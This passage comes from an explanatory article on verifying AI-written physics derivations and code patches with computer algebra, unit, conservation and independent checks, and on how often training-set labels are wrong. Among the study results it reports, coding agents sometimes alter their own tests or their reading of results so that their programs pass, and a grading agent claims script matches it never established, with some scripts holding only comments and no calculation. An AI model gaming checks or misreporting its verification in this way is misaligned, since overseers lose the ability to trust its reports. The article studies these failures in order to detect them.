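| o4-mini-high, level 4 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 5 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, level 4 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 12 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, majority vote solved more problems one level down, 11 against 10. Over both levels, step checking solved 16 of the 25 problems and majority vote solved 15. Step checking's lead at the higher level, two problems out of 11, is weak evidence. If two equally good methods differed on only two problems, a given one of them would win both a quarter of the time. The weakest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained the most, going from five problems to eight at level 4.

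Step checking has an advantage over majority vote on hard problems because a verifier can still find the correct answer when it is in the minority, as it often is. On 20 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 16 with either method.

The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from computer algebra. The agent examined the solution step by step and also ran scripts, and Gao and colleagues credit both. They did not test an agent that examined the steps without SymPy.

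Choosing the best of 50 solutions is also easier than labeling each one correctly. The tie-breaker was needed on 31% of the problems, which the researchers take as a sign that solutions with different answers often get a perfect score. When two solutions have different answers, at least one must be wrong, so a developer who used the agent's scores to fill a training set would include wrong derivations.

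All three models are now dated, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can solve or how well they would write the scripts. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (October 2026), a benchmark paper, covers 39 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It still grades the final answer. SymPy compares the answer with the reference, and if that comparison fails or is inconclusive, an LLM judge decides whether the two are equivalent.

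### Checking equations while the model writes

A verifier can also work without a grading agent. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), who also created the ASyMOB benchmark, check equations while a model is still writing its solution. Their software searches the text for completed equations and splits a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c. SymPy then evaluates both sides of each equation at sample values of the variables, as in ASyMOB's answer checker.

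Each check has one of four outcomes: the equation *holds* at the values tested, it *fails*, it is *not evaluable*, or the check reaches its time limit (a *timeout*). Only a failure interrupts the model. The software then deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty step and adds a short message that marks the line as incorrect and gives the two unequal values. The model must find and repair the mistake itself. It receives at most three of these messages per question.

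The researchers tested three models with downloadable weights on 2,700 easy and intermediate ASyMOB problems, with five attempts at each.

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers with at least one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and answers became only 6–7% longer. The gains came almost entirely from answers in which the software found a failed equation. Depending on the model, it found a failed equation in 22–72% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, and 21–51% of those ended up correct after the intervention. The models improved most on problems they could already solve some of the time, which makes sense, because the message identifies a mistake but contains no new method.

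A failed equation does not reliably show that a whole solution is wrong, however. Without checks, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its final answers wrong. When the researchers ran the same test on all of the finished solutions, it flagged more than half. So at least 15% of the solutions contained a failed equation but still reached the right answer. The model may have corrected some of these mistakes. In other cases, the equation may have been true under the problem's assumptions but not at the values that SymPy tried. For example, √(x² + 2xy + y²) = x + y is true if x and y are lengths, but false if both are negative.

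The software also skips many of the lines that matter most in physics. It ignores equations with a single symbol on one side, because these are usually definitions, and equations whose two sides contain different variables, because these are usually conditions to solve. Suppose a model writes this about a ball on level ground:

R = 2v² sin θ cos θ / g = v² sin 2θ / g

The software skips the first equality, which contains the physics, and checks only the second, which is trigonometry. It would also skip ½mv² = mgh, the statement that a falling object's potential energy becomes kinetic energy. Elimelech and colleagues state that the method checks for local errors in manipulation and can't verify whether a step follows from the problem.

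Developers differ in what they do with a step that the software can't check. Elimelech and colleagues let the model continue. Gao and colleagues' agent sometimes marked such steps down, which produces false negatives. *HELIOS* (2026) describes an AI agent for optimising trajectories that risks false positives instead. SymPy normally recomputes the derivatives in one step of the agent's derivation. In complicated cases, such as a solar sail, the simplification may run out of time, and the system then skips the check and relies on the language model's derivation. A label of "correct" would then cover an unchecked step.

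### What the model still decides

When a language model writes the check, SymPy guarantees only the result of the script, because the model decides which claims to check and how to express them in code. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a verifier for symbolic mathematics that passed all 42 of its own test cases. In use, the language model under test broke each problem into parts for the verifier to check. The model sometimes chose the wrong parts, and the verifier never received the final answer. Adding the verifier did not improve accuracy.

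*Solver Agent* (2026) describes an AI system for theoretical physics that keeps a written record of each step and the earlier results that support it. Before the system releases an answer, a reviewing process works backwards from the answer to the problem statement, checking for missing steps and unrecorded assumptions. Any later change to the solution cancels the approval. This makes steps less likely to go unreviewed, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the recorded support is sufficient.

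How a script is written matters as much as which step it checks. In the earlier example, dividing x² = x by x loses the solution 0. A script that only substitutes the remaining answer, 1, into the original equation runs correctly but passes the invalid step. Solving the original equation in SymPy gives both 0 and 1, which exposes the lost solution. Yin calls the weakness of substitution a "completeness blind spot", because it can confirm a proposed solution but can't show that there are no others.

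Gao and colleagues' published examples contain mismatches between scripts and steps. In the dark matter problem, the solution's final formula contains 1 + erfc(y), where erfc(y) means 1 − erf(y), but the correct simplification gives 1 + erf(y). The agent's script, as printed, contains the correct expression, which the agent typed in without deriving it. The agent still recorded that the script matched the solution. If bσ = 1, where b is another quantity in the problem, the solution's expression equals 1.32 and the correct one equals 1.68. The agent's mistake did not change the verdict, because the solution had already failed.

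The other example concerns the creation of particles in an expanding universe, and one step claims that the imaginary part of an integral is

−√(k² − m²a²) / H

The agent's script does not perform the integration. It starts from a formula that the agent wrote out itself, and asks SymPy only for the imaginary part. As printed, that formula leads to

−(ma/H) · √(k²/(m²a²) − 1) = −√(k² − m²a²) / H

which is exactly what the solution claims. But the output printed beside the script has an extra a in the denominator, and the agent marked the step wrong because of this difference. The solution was indeed wrong overall, so the label was right even though the script did not support the stated reason. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the script did no symbolic integration and that this verification is less convincing than the dark matter one. They also found that the agent sometimes put its reasoning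 in the comments of a script and ran no calculation at all.

If the model writes its steps in a form that software can read directly, there is no need to translate prose into code. *SymStep* (2026) does this for logical reasoning and checks every intermediate claim with a fixed procedure instead of a language model. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does it for scientific calculations. Each step names an operation, its inputs, and the result with its units. The verifier repeats the operation and accepts the step if its result agrees with the model's to within 0.001% and the units match.

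This check catches errors in arithmetic and units but not errors of meaning. Suppose a 1,000-kilogram car slows from 20 to 10 metres per second, and a problem asks for its kinetic energy afterwards. A step that uses the initial speed gives 200,000 joules instead of 50,000, but the verifier accepts it because the multiplication and units are right. A step that applies the wrong physical law can pass in the same way.

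Zi and colleagues used this weakness to create training data. They had GPT-5.2 alter correct steps by swapping one quantity for another with the same units, or one formula for another, and software recalculated the result so that the step would still pass. They used the resulting 140,000 wrong steps, all of which the verifier accepts, to train a neural network to recognise steps that are computed correctly but don't fit the problem. The judgement about meaning therefore again comes from a language model. Another language model lists the problem's known quantities before the reasoning starts. It captured all of them in 95.2% of cases. In the rest, the verifier checks calculations that start from an incomplete or incorrect list.

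## Which physical and conceptual errors do the checks miss?

A *conceptual error* is a wrong choice of physical law, model, assumption or range of validity. A solution can contain one and still have correct algebra and code, so a check that examines only the algebra and code will pass it.

### Valid working from the wrong physics

A 10-gram bullet flies horizontally at 300 metres per second and lodges in a 1-kilogram block of wood hanging from strings. How high does the block swing? Physicists call this arrangement a ballistic pendulum.

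The correct solution has two stages. Momentum (mass times velocity) stays the same during the impact, so the block and bullet move off together at 0.01 × 300 / 1.01 = 2.97 metres per second. Their kinetic energy then turns into height, and they rise 0.45 metres. With m for the bullet's mass, M for the block's mass, v for the bullet's speed and g for the acceleration due to gravity, the height is

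h = (m / (m + M))² · v² / 2g

Another solver may assume that energy conservation covers the whole event. This solver sets the bullet's kinetic energy, ½mv² or 450 joules, equal to the final potential energy, (m + M)gh, and gets

h = (m / (m + M)) · v² / 2g

This gives 45 metres, which is 101 times too high. The mistake is to assume that the kinetic energy survives the impact, when about 99% of it goes into heating and tearing the wood. But every line of algebra follows from the one before, and the answer is in metres. The code also runs:

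```python
def rise(m, M, v, g=9.8):
    return m * v**2 / (2 * g * (m + M))
```

The Infinite Problem Generator, which computes reference answers with programs like this one, would probably not reject the result, because it is finite and positive. Sharan and colleagues flag a displacement as unrealistic only if it exceeds 10¹⁵ metres, about a tenth of a light year.

In the second problem, the formula is correct but does not apply. A solid sphere starts from rest on a 45° slope, and the coefficient of friction μ, which sets the largest friction force the surface can supply, is 0.1. What is the sphere's acceleration? Many textbooks give the formula for a sphere that rolls without slipping:

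a = (5/7) g sin θ = 4.95 m/s²

Friction is what makes the sphere turn. Rolling without slipping takes a friction force of (2/7)mg sin θ, and the surface can supply at most μmg cos θ, so μ must be at least (2/7) tan θ. On a 45° slope that is 0.286. With a coefficient of only 0.1, the sphere slips, and its acceleration is

a = g (sin θ − μ cos θ) = 6.24 m/s²

The rolling formula is 21% too low here. It doesn't contain μ, so a program can evaluate it without using the friction coefficient, which shows that the formula doesn't apply. Each input is also reasonable on its own, since steep slopes and slippery surfaces both exist. If the problem stated both that the sphere rolls without slipping and that the coefficient is 0.1, it would contradict itself and have no correct answer.

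### Seven kinds of error

Errors like these fall into at least seven kinds, and each needs a different check:

| Kind of error | Example | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong law | Conserving energy through the bullet's impact | Compare momentum before and after the impact |
| Wrong regime or approximation | Using the small-swing formula for a pendulum released at 90° | Solve the full equation of motion numerically |
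| Violated constraint | Using the rolling formula when μ is 0.1 | Compare the friction needed with the friction available |
| Unphysical root | Choosing a solution that lies outside the object | Apply limits taken from this particular problem |
| Wrong boundary condition | Treating a pipe with one closed end as open at both ends | Test the solution at each end of the pipe |
| Convention mismatch | Answering +10 when the reference is −10 because "up" has the opposite sign | Convert both answers to one convention |
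| Text and code disagree | The text asks for the final speed but the code returns the initial one | Solve the problem from its text alone |

A good formula can be used outside the range where it holds. For example, the formula 2π√(L/g) for the period of a pendulum of length L is accurate only for small swings. A one-metre pendulum released from 90° takes 2.37 seconds to swing there and back, but the formula gives 2.01. The formula doesn't include the size of the swing, so a program that uses it will run for any angle.

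Confusing a pipe open at both ends with one closed at one end changes the calculated frequency of its lowest note by a factor of two. The lowest note of a pipe open at both ends has frequency c/2L, where c is the speed of sound and L is the pipe's length. Closing one end lowers it to c/4L, because the air can't move in and out there. For a half-metre pipe, the frequencies are 343 and 172 hertz. Both notes satisfy the same wave equation, so a script that only substitutes the solution into that equation will accept either one. To catch the error, the script must also check that the solution describes the air correctly at each end of the pipe.

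An example printed in Sharan and colleagues shows the difficulty of choosing the right root. In a problem about a 15-gram dart and a 12-kilogram log with a radius of 25 centimetres, the program solves a quadratic equation for a height h. The roots are about 0.125 metres and 200 metres. Both are finite and positive, so general limits on sign and size don't rule out either one. The program sensibly looks for a root no larger than the log's radius, but if neither root qualifies, its last line returns one of them anyway.

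The Generator's formula library is meant to keep wrong physics out, but in the same example it has no effect on the answer. Sharan and colleagues list six of its formulas for this problem. The printed program calls only one of them, for the velocity of the dart and log's common centre of mass, and never uses the result. The answer comes entirely from the quadratic equation, which the model wrote itself, so the library would not have prevented an error in that equation's physics.

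### How often the Generator's problems had such faults

Sharan and colleagues also had the language model Gemini 3 check samples of the problems for a list of possible faults, including impossible physics and mismatches between the text and the solution. They report that more than 99% of the problems that use two or three formulas were valid. About 12% contained information that the solution did not need, such as the atmospheric pressure in a simple gravity problem, but they consider this useful because a student also has to decide which information matters.

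Problems with four to six formulas were worse. Between about 4% and 15% had faults in their logic or in the match between text and code. The most common fault, at about 15%, was a program that computed the intermediate values correctly but did not use them to compute the quantity the problem asked for. The researchers also found that randomly chosen values could violate physical constraints, and they named friction requirements as the main remaining risk. The problem of the sphere on the slope has a fault of this type.

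The dataset has 260 problems with four to six formulas, so rates of 4–15% would mean roughly 10 to 39 faulty ones. This estimate is rough because the paper does not state how many problems the judge read, and because the judge is from the same model family as the generator and may make some of the same conceptual errors. Still, nearly all of these problems had passed the execution check.

Limits on single variables would not have caught the error in the sphere problem. The Generator requires a friction coefficient between 0 and 1, and 0.1 is well inside that range, but whether the sphere rolls without slipping depends on both the coefficient and the angle. The limit would also reject some realistic problems, because soft racing tyres on a dry track can have a coefficient above 1. A better check would test the condition μ ≥ (2/7) tan θ, stored with the rolling formula, whenever a program uses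 that formula. Somebody would have to write such a condition for every formula, and the check would not help if the model picked the wrong formula but satisfied its conditions.

### Derivations that are coherent but unphysical

A model can also reach a given equation without understanding what its symbols stand for. Meadows, James and Freitas (2024) tested this in *Exploring the Limits of Fine-grained LLM-based Physics Inference via Premise Removal Interventions*. They gave GPT-4 a target equation from roughly graduate-level physics, along with the premises needed to derive it. They then removed one or two premises, so that the model had to recall them or find another route. They marked 300 derivations by hand and judged 83% correct with every premise present, 73% with one missing and 57% with two missing.

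These percentages measure mathematical coherence. The researchers were deliberately lenient about physics and expected professional physicists to give lower marks, especially when two premises were missing. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the figures don't show how often current models fail. The individual mistakes are more useful because they show which errors a derivation can contain unnoticed if nobody checks the physics.

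One derivation needed σ² to equal the inner product of a vector g with itself, written ⟨g|g⟩. GPT-4 defined ⟨g| as the whole integral for σ² and |g⟩ as 1. Multiplying them gives the target equation, but neither is a vector. The model had worked backwards from the answer. Meadows and colleagues saw this so often that they suggest it may be the main way language models derive a given equation.

Another derivation treated position and momentum in quantum mechanics as if they could be multiplied in either order. The order matters because x̂p̂ − p̂x̂ equals iħ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle follows from this difference. Computer algebra might miss the mistake, because SymPy assumes by default that symbols behave like ordinary numbers and reduces xp − px to zero. To catch it, whoever writes the check has to know that position and momentum do not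 commute and declare the symbols that way.

In a third case, GPT-4 was deriving Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one material to another. It had the light cross the boundary at one metre per second without bending.

### Do conceptual errors shrink as models improve?

Newer studies sort wrong answers by cause and find that conceptual errors are harder to reduce than some others. In *Advancing and Evaluating AI Agents for Frontier Physics Research*, Miao, Jin and colleagues (2026) adapted 100 research tasks from papers in *Physical Review Letters*. An LLM judge assigned each failure to one of three causes. A *coverage* error is the omission of part of what the task requires. An *analytical* error is a mistake in the derivation, calculation or code when the starting physics is suitable. A *conceptual* error is the use of the wrong law, model, assumption or boundary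 condition.

The researchers compared a simple agent with a more elaborate one that explores several solution paths, runs code to check its numbers and has a separate critic. With GPT-5.4, the elaborate agent raised the average score from 44.8 to 51.1 out of 100, and coverage errors fell from 50.8% to 37.6% of failures. Across the eight models tested, the share of conceptual errors changed relatively little, while analytical errors usually made up a larger share of the remaining failures. The extra searching and checking helped the agent finish the work much more than it helped correct its choice of physics.

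In *Reason, Reward, Refine*, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained models with feedback that depended on the type of mistake. When a solution contained a calculation error, GPT-4o wrote Python code to redo the calculation, and the feedback included the output. When it contained a conceptual error, the feedback included relevant entries from a physics formula sheet. Human evaluators then classified the mistakes in wrong answers to a set of 370 physics problems. An answer could have more than one kind of mistake.

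| Share of wrong answers with each error | Conceptual, before | Conceptual, after | Calculation, before | Calculation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 38.6% | 66.1% | 52.1% | 31.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 89.7% | 68.7% | 55.0% | 27.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 73.8% | 42.7% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini 3.8B | 50.8% | 56.7% | 56.9% | 23.5% |

Calculation errors became much less common in three of the four models. Conceptual errors became less common in two and more common in the other two. An error type can make up a larger share of wrong answers without becoming more frequent, because every model also answered 18 to 20 percentage points more of the problems correctly. For Phi, conceptual errors probably fell from about 34 per 100 problems to 27, while for Qwen they probably rose from about 27 to 33. These four models are tiny by current standards, but the result fits the kind of feedback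 used. Running code gives the value of 0.01 × 300 / 1.01, whereas a formula sheet lists both conservation laws without showing which one applies to the bullet.

### Checking the units

A developer could automate the quick tests physicists use on suspicious formulas. The oldest is dimensional analysis, which checks that both sides of an equation have the same kind of unit. It catches any formula that gives a speed where the problem asks for a distance.

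A unit check can't catch an error in a pure number. The right and wrong heights for the ballistic pendulum differ only by the factor m / (m + M), which has no units because it is a mass divided by a mass. A solver could square this factor, leave it out or turn it upside down, and the answer would still be in metres. The two frequencies for the pipe differ by a factor of two, and both are in hertz. Different quantities can also share a unit. Energy and torque (turning force), for example, are both measured in newtons times metres.

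A carelessly implemented unit check is weaker still. In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) tried adding a reward for units when training a model on physics problems. The software looked for numbers followed by unit names and gave 0.15 points if it recognised every name, but it did not compare the unit with the quantity the problem asked for. It gave further points for a boxed answer and a readable fraction. In one example, the correct answer was 19.6 newtons, but a response of 42.0 could still receive 0.45 points out of a possible 1.

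Yang compared this scheme with one that rewarded only correct answers. The simpler reward produced scores 4.9 to 8.9 percentage points higher on three of four benchmarks with open-ended questions, and almost equal scores on the fourth. The comparison used one training run for each reward and tested all the extra terms together, so we can't tell how much harm the unit term did. A reward for genuine dimensional consistency might do better, but Yang found that the original model's recurring mistakes included wrong shortcuts with consistent dimensions, which even a stricter unit check would have passed.

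### Checking conservation laws

A program can add up the energy or momentum before and after an event and flag any difference. For the ballistic pendulum, whether this catches the error depends on which quantity the program adds up. In the wrong solution, the block and bullet leave the impact at almost 30 metres per second, with about ten times the bullet's initial momentum, so a momentum check flags it. A check on kinetic and potential energy passes this solution, because all 450 joules remain after the impact, and flags the correct one, in which only about 4.5 joules remain.

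The energy check has the same problem with the sphere, which loses 6.93 joules of potential energy per kilogram for each metre it travels down the slope. Under the rolling formula, all of this becomes kinetic energy, so the energy balances. But the sphere slips, so it gains only 6.43 joules of kinetic energy, and friction turns the other half joule into heat. The check can catch the error only if somebody knows that the sphere slips, and anybody who knew that would not have used the rolling formula.

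Yang's reward subtracted 0.25 points if the energy or momentum balance was off by more than 5%. The software looked up which balance to test in notes stored with each problem, so a person or a model had already decided which quantity should be conserved.

Even the right conservation law may allow more than one answer. Suppose a moving ball hits an identical ball at rest. If they stick together, both move off at half the original speed. If they bounce perfectly, the first ball stops and the second moves off at the full speed. Total momentum is the same in both cases, so a solution that uses the wrong case can get the second ball's speed wrong by a factor of two and still pass a momentum check.

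### Checking limiting and special cases

Another test is to push a formula to an extreme where the answer is obvious. In the ballistic pendulum, the block should not rise if the bullet has no speed or if the block is infinitely heavy. If the block has no mass, the bullet should climb as high as it would alone, v²/2g. The correct and wrong formulas both pass these three tests, but they differ in how fast the height shrinks as the block gets heavier. Doubling the mass of a heavy block should reduce the rise to about a quarter, and the wrong formula reduces it only to about half. A checker would need the correct behaviour in advance to use this difference.

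This test works better on the sphere problem if the checker picks the right extreme. On a flat surface, the rolling formula correctly gives zero acceleration. On a vertical wall, the sphere doesn't press against the surface, so there is no friction and it should fall freely at 9.8 metres per second squared, but the formula gives 7.0. The formula therefore can't hold at every angle, though this doesn't prove that it fails at 45°. A checker that rejected every solution using the formula would also reject correct ones, such as one for a sphere on a 10° slope, which needs a friction coefficient of only 0.05 to roll.

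Engineering software offers more evidence on such tests. Engineers use the finite element method to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. The method divides an object into a mesh of small pieces and solves equations for all of them together. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had six models write finite element programs for 17 tasks. Each model worked as an agent that could run its code, write its own tests and revise before submitting. Of the 926 programs submitted, 249 (27%) disagreed with the reference programs.

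Language models then read the records of all 249 failures to work out why the agents' own checks had not prevented them:

| Weakness in the agent's checks | Failed submissions |
|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 182 (73.1%) |
| The agent relied on general consistency checks | 175 (70.3%) |
| The tests and the program shared an error | 71 (28.5%) |
| The agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 30 (12.0%) |
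| The agent changed the program after its last test | 15 (6.0%) |
| The tests allowed too large an error | 11 (4.4%) |

Many submissions had several weaknesses, and 55% had both of the first two. The percentages describe only failures, and some of the 677 correct programs may have had equally thin tests, so the table doesn't show how much each weakness raised the risk. The failures were also hard to classify. The three judges chose different sets of labels for 145 of the 249 cases, and a fourth model settled them.

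In one case, GLM-5.2 wrote a program for vibrations in a solid object and confirmed that the stiffness matrix, the table of numbers that relates forces to movements, was symmetric. It also checked that the object behaved properly when it moved without changing shape, and that the geometry was right for a cube. The program then failed on a mesh of distorted pieces. Many wrong programs pass these checks too. If every number in a stiffness matrix were double its correct value, the matrix would still be symmetric and moving the whole object would still produce no internal force, but the object would bend half as far as it should under a steady load.

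GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program for the same task only on a cube aligned with the coordinate axes, and the program also failed on the distorted mesh. A cube is easy to test, but many terms in the equations are zero there, so an error in one of them doesn't affect the result. GPT-5.6 Luna's test allowed an error larger than the movement it was meant to measure, so a program that always returned zero would have passed.

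General checks do find some errors. In another experiment, Hamdi and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 write a program for rubber-like materials while GPT-6 Astra tested it. The program matched a known solution for uniform stretching to within about 10⁻¹¹, but this showed only that it was right in one easy case. Astra then moved the whole boundary of the object by the same amount. The inside should have moved with it, but one interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced the fault to an incorrect derivative and corrected it.

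### Comparing with an independent calculation

The most powerful remedy is to redo the whole calculation in a different way. This needs no list of likely mistakes, and it can expose a wrong factor of two, a wrong boundary condition or a missing term. One example comes from lattice quantum chromodynamics, which calculates how quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, behave on a grid of points in space and time. In *LQCDMASTER*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) built an agent on GPT-5.4 that writes programs for such calculations. They tested it on 70 tasks, and for each one they ran the agent's program and a program written by experts on the same data.

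All 70 of the agent's programs ran. 63 matched the experts' results to within about 10⁻¹², three differed only by an overall sign, and four were wrong. A label based only on whether the code ran would have accepted the four wrong programs, about 6% of the total. All four came from the 15 tasks on how baryons (particles made of three quarks, such as the proton) respond to an outside influence, an error rate of 27% for that group. These programs had also passed the agent's checks on the structure of the code, and only the comparison with the experts' numbers revealed the errors.

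The three sign differences came from different conventions, and the results agreed once the researchers reversed the sign. A strict verifier would have rejected these programs, but one that ignored every overall sign would also accept real errors, such as a force that points the wrong way. The task has to state the sign convention so that a verifier can distinguish these errors from a different choice of convention.

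A second calculation is useful only if it doesn't start from the same mistake as the first. Two solvers who both assume that the pipe is open at both ends will agree on a frequency that is twice the correct value. A simulation of the sphere will confirm the figure of 4.95 if its author has programmed the sphere to roll. In Hamdi and colleagues' study, 28.5% of the failures involved this kind of shared mistake. Kimi K3, for example, used the wrong meaning of a number that describes how a metal hardens as it deforms, both in its program and in the expected results of its tests. The tests therefore passed, but four of the five reference checks failed.

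Giving the two jobs to different models may reduce this risk. In the experiment that paired Fable with Astra, the tester could read the task description and run the program but could not see the source code. With Astra writing and Fable testing, 79 of 85 programs were correct, compared with 70 when Astra wrote alone. With the roles reversed, 75 were correct, compared with 74 for Fable alone. The models working alone had only one attempt and could not run their code, so even the larger gain may come partly from the chance to run and revise.

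Independent calculations also take a lot of expert time. The lattice researchers report that an expert needs about an hour to write a program for the simplest type of task and eight hours for the baryon tasks that produced all four errors, while the agent needs about 11 minutes for one of those. A developer who wants thousands of labeled samples can't have an expert write a program for each one, and the agent saves the most time on the tasks that most need checking.

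New research may have no reference result to compare with. The agent also did a calculation that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had done before. They checked it against a separately written program, and the two agreed within the statistical uncertainty of the data. That is good evidence against a large mistake, but an error smaller than the uncertainty would have passed. The comparison was much looser than the 10⁻¹² they required on the 70 tasks.

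## How often are the labels in code training sets wrong?

Software repairs are easier to audit than physics problems. Every task comes with a reference fix and tests, so an auditor can write a different patch, run it and see which label it gets. In 2026, several groups did this for the task collections that developers use to train and compare coding models. Their reported error rates range from about 1% to about 60%, mainly because they counted different things.

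### A requirement that the issue leaves out

Moto is a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their software without using the real ones. A user reported that removing a nonexistent permission raised no error in Moto, whereas the real service raises ResourceNotFoundException. A patch that adds this error resolves the issue as written, but the hidden test also requires the error to include the message "No policy is associated with the given resource." That message isn't in the issue, so a correct patch with any other wording fails the test and the verifier labels it wrong.

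The admission rule for such tasks can't catch this, because the reference fix contains the message and passes. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a small model attempt the task eight times, and it failed every time. After they added a sentence stating the message to the issue, the same model passed seven times out of eight.

### Judging every assertion in SWE-Gym

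The Moto task belongs to SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 training tasks built from real issues and the tests of the pull requests that resolved them. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates and unusable tasks, and had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, screen the other 2,265. For the 2,001 tasks that reached the main stage, both models saw the issue, the reference fix and the surrounding code, and judged whether each assertion (a single check inside a test) in the fail-to-pass tests might reject a correct patch. They did not see how often anyone had solved each task.

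To check each suspicion, a coding agent based on each model wrote an alternative patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the disputed detail, then ran the tests on it. The task counted as faulty only if the assertion rejected a patch that the model used to write it considered a reasonable reading of the issue. For 374 tasks, the two models reviewed each other's patches and debated, mostly because they disagreed or were unsure. This cleared 171 of those tasks.

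The audit found that 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks, or 55%, have a test that rejects a correct fix. Both models confirmed the verdict for 963 of these tasks, and only one did for the other 128. About half of the verdicts involve behaviour that the issue doesn't specify. Function names that the issue doesn't include, exact strings like Moto's message, and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth of the verdicts.

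Running the alternative patch proves that the test depends on the disputed detail, but a model still judges whether a reasonable programmer could have chosen differently. To check that judgment, two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the flagged assertions without knowing the verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that neither the issue nor the existing code determines what the assertion requires. Among 30 assertions from tasks that the audit had kept, one researcher found only three that were similarly undetermined, and the other found one.

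The two people agreed with the audit on all eight assertions from tasks that the small model never solved, but on only 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes solved. So the audit may be too strict on the easier tasks.

### Never solved often means mislabeled

Developers often drop tasks that their model never solves, treating them as too hard. Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by giving a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, eight attempts at each task. They then chose 512 original tasks for training, including 77 that the model had never solved and 435 that it had solved one to seven times. Of the 77, 74% had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the 435. Including tasks that the researchers later repaired by adding a requirement to the issue raises these shares to 83% and 28%.

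Some contrast is unavoidable, because a test that rejects nearly every correct fix makes its task nearly unsolvable. The contrast also doesn't depend entirely on the two models' judgment. In *PAIChecker* (2026), human annotators marked the tasks whose pull request doesn't match the issue, and by those labels the shares are 61% and 21%. *The Verification Horizon* reports the same pattern in another collection, where low-quality tasks were much more common among those that a Qwen model never solved.

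Dropping the never-solved tasks removes many faulty labels but few of the ones that affect training. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail, because their rewards are all the same. In three training runs on the 512 tasks, the never-solved faulty tasks produced 11.1% of the groups but 0.9% of the groups with differing rewards. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved produced 19.5% of the groups with differing rewards, and the filter keeps all of those tasks.

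One of these tasks comes from pandas, a library for working with tables of data. The issue describes a kind of input that should be discouraged but doesn't give the wording of a warning. The hidden test passes only if the warning contains the exact sentence that the pandas developers later wrote. In one group of eight responses, every patch added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO then made the two passing responses more probable and those four less probable. A model is most likely to produce the exact sentence if it was trained on later versions of pandas, so the reward here favours memory over skill in fixing bugs.

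In another Moto task, the issue is a request to split one function's long results into pages, but the tests also require this change in a second function that the issue never mentions. In two of the training runs, the model made 40 attempts, and 30 failed only the second function's test. Only one attempt changed the second function, and it was the only one to earn a reward.

### Wrong patches that pass

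Zhang and colleagues also looked for false positives. For 512 tasks that remained after the audit, they collected 1,854 different patches by Qwen3.5-9B that passed the tests. Both auditing models labeled every patch as correct, incorrect or uncertain, without seeing the tests or the reference fix. A patch counted as a false positive only if both models called it incorrect and running a script confirmed this. The script had to give the same output for the original code and the reference fix, but a different output for the patch, so it detects when a patch breaks something that used to work. For example, a patch might correct the leap-year function for 1900 but make it reject all years before 1583, which the original code and the reference fix both accept. A script that ran the function on the year 1200 would reveal the damage.

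By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. Another 37.3% were undetermined, and both models labeled the remaining 36.6% correct. The undetermined group includes 172 patches that both models labeled incorrect but no script confirmed as faulty. An incomplete fix that breaks nothing also can't count as wrong under this rule, so the true rate could be well above 26.1%.

The rate could also be lower. The two human judges reviewed 15 of the confirmed false positives, and one judged 10 of them incorrect while the other judged 12 incorrect. If those proportions hold for all the confirmed cases, the ones that are really wrong make up 17–21% of passing patches. The models also disagreed widely, with Claude labeling 705 of the 1,854 patches incorrect and GPT labeling 1,088.

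The wrong patches were spread across all levels of difficulty, making up 19% to 36% of passing patches at each level, while false negatives clustered in hard tasks. About half of the tasks with a passing patch had at least one wrong one.

### Training on the audited tasks

To test whether better labels produce a better model, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of 512 tasks, three times each. The original and audited sets had the same number of never-solved tasks and nearly the same average difficulty. The third set replaced the never-solved tasks in the original set with ones the model sometimes solved. The fourth was the audited set plus 493 tests made from the scripts that had exposed false positives. The table gives average scores on tasks from two benchmarks that share no projects with the training tasks.

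| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original ones. On each benchmark alone, the best runs on original tasks overlap with the worst runs on audited tasks. Averaged over both benchmarks, every one of the three audited runs improved more than every one of the three original runs, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the two sets were equally good. This is reasonable evidence for one small model. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired issue, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of replacing faulty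 tasks with sound ones.

Replacing the never-solved tasks brought no such gain, even though it gave the model more groups to learn from than any other set did. That fits the finding that the filter keeps the faulty tasks that have mixed rewards.

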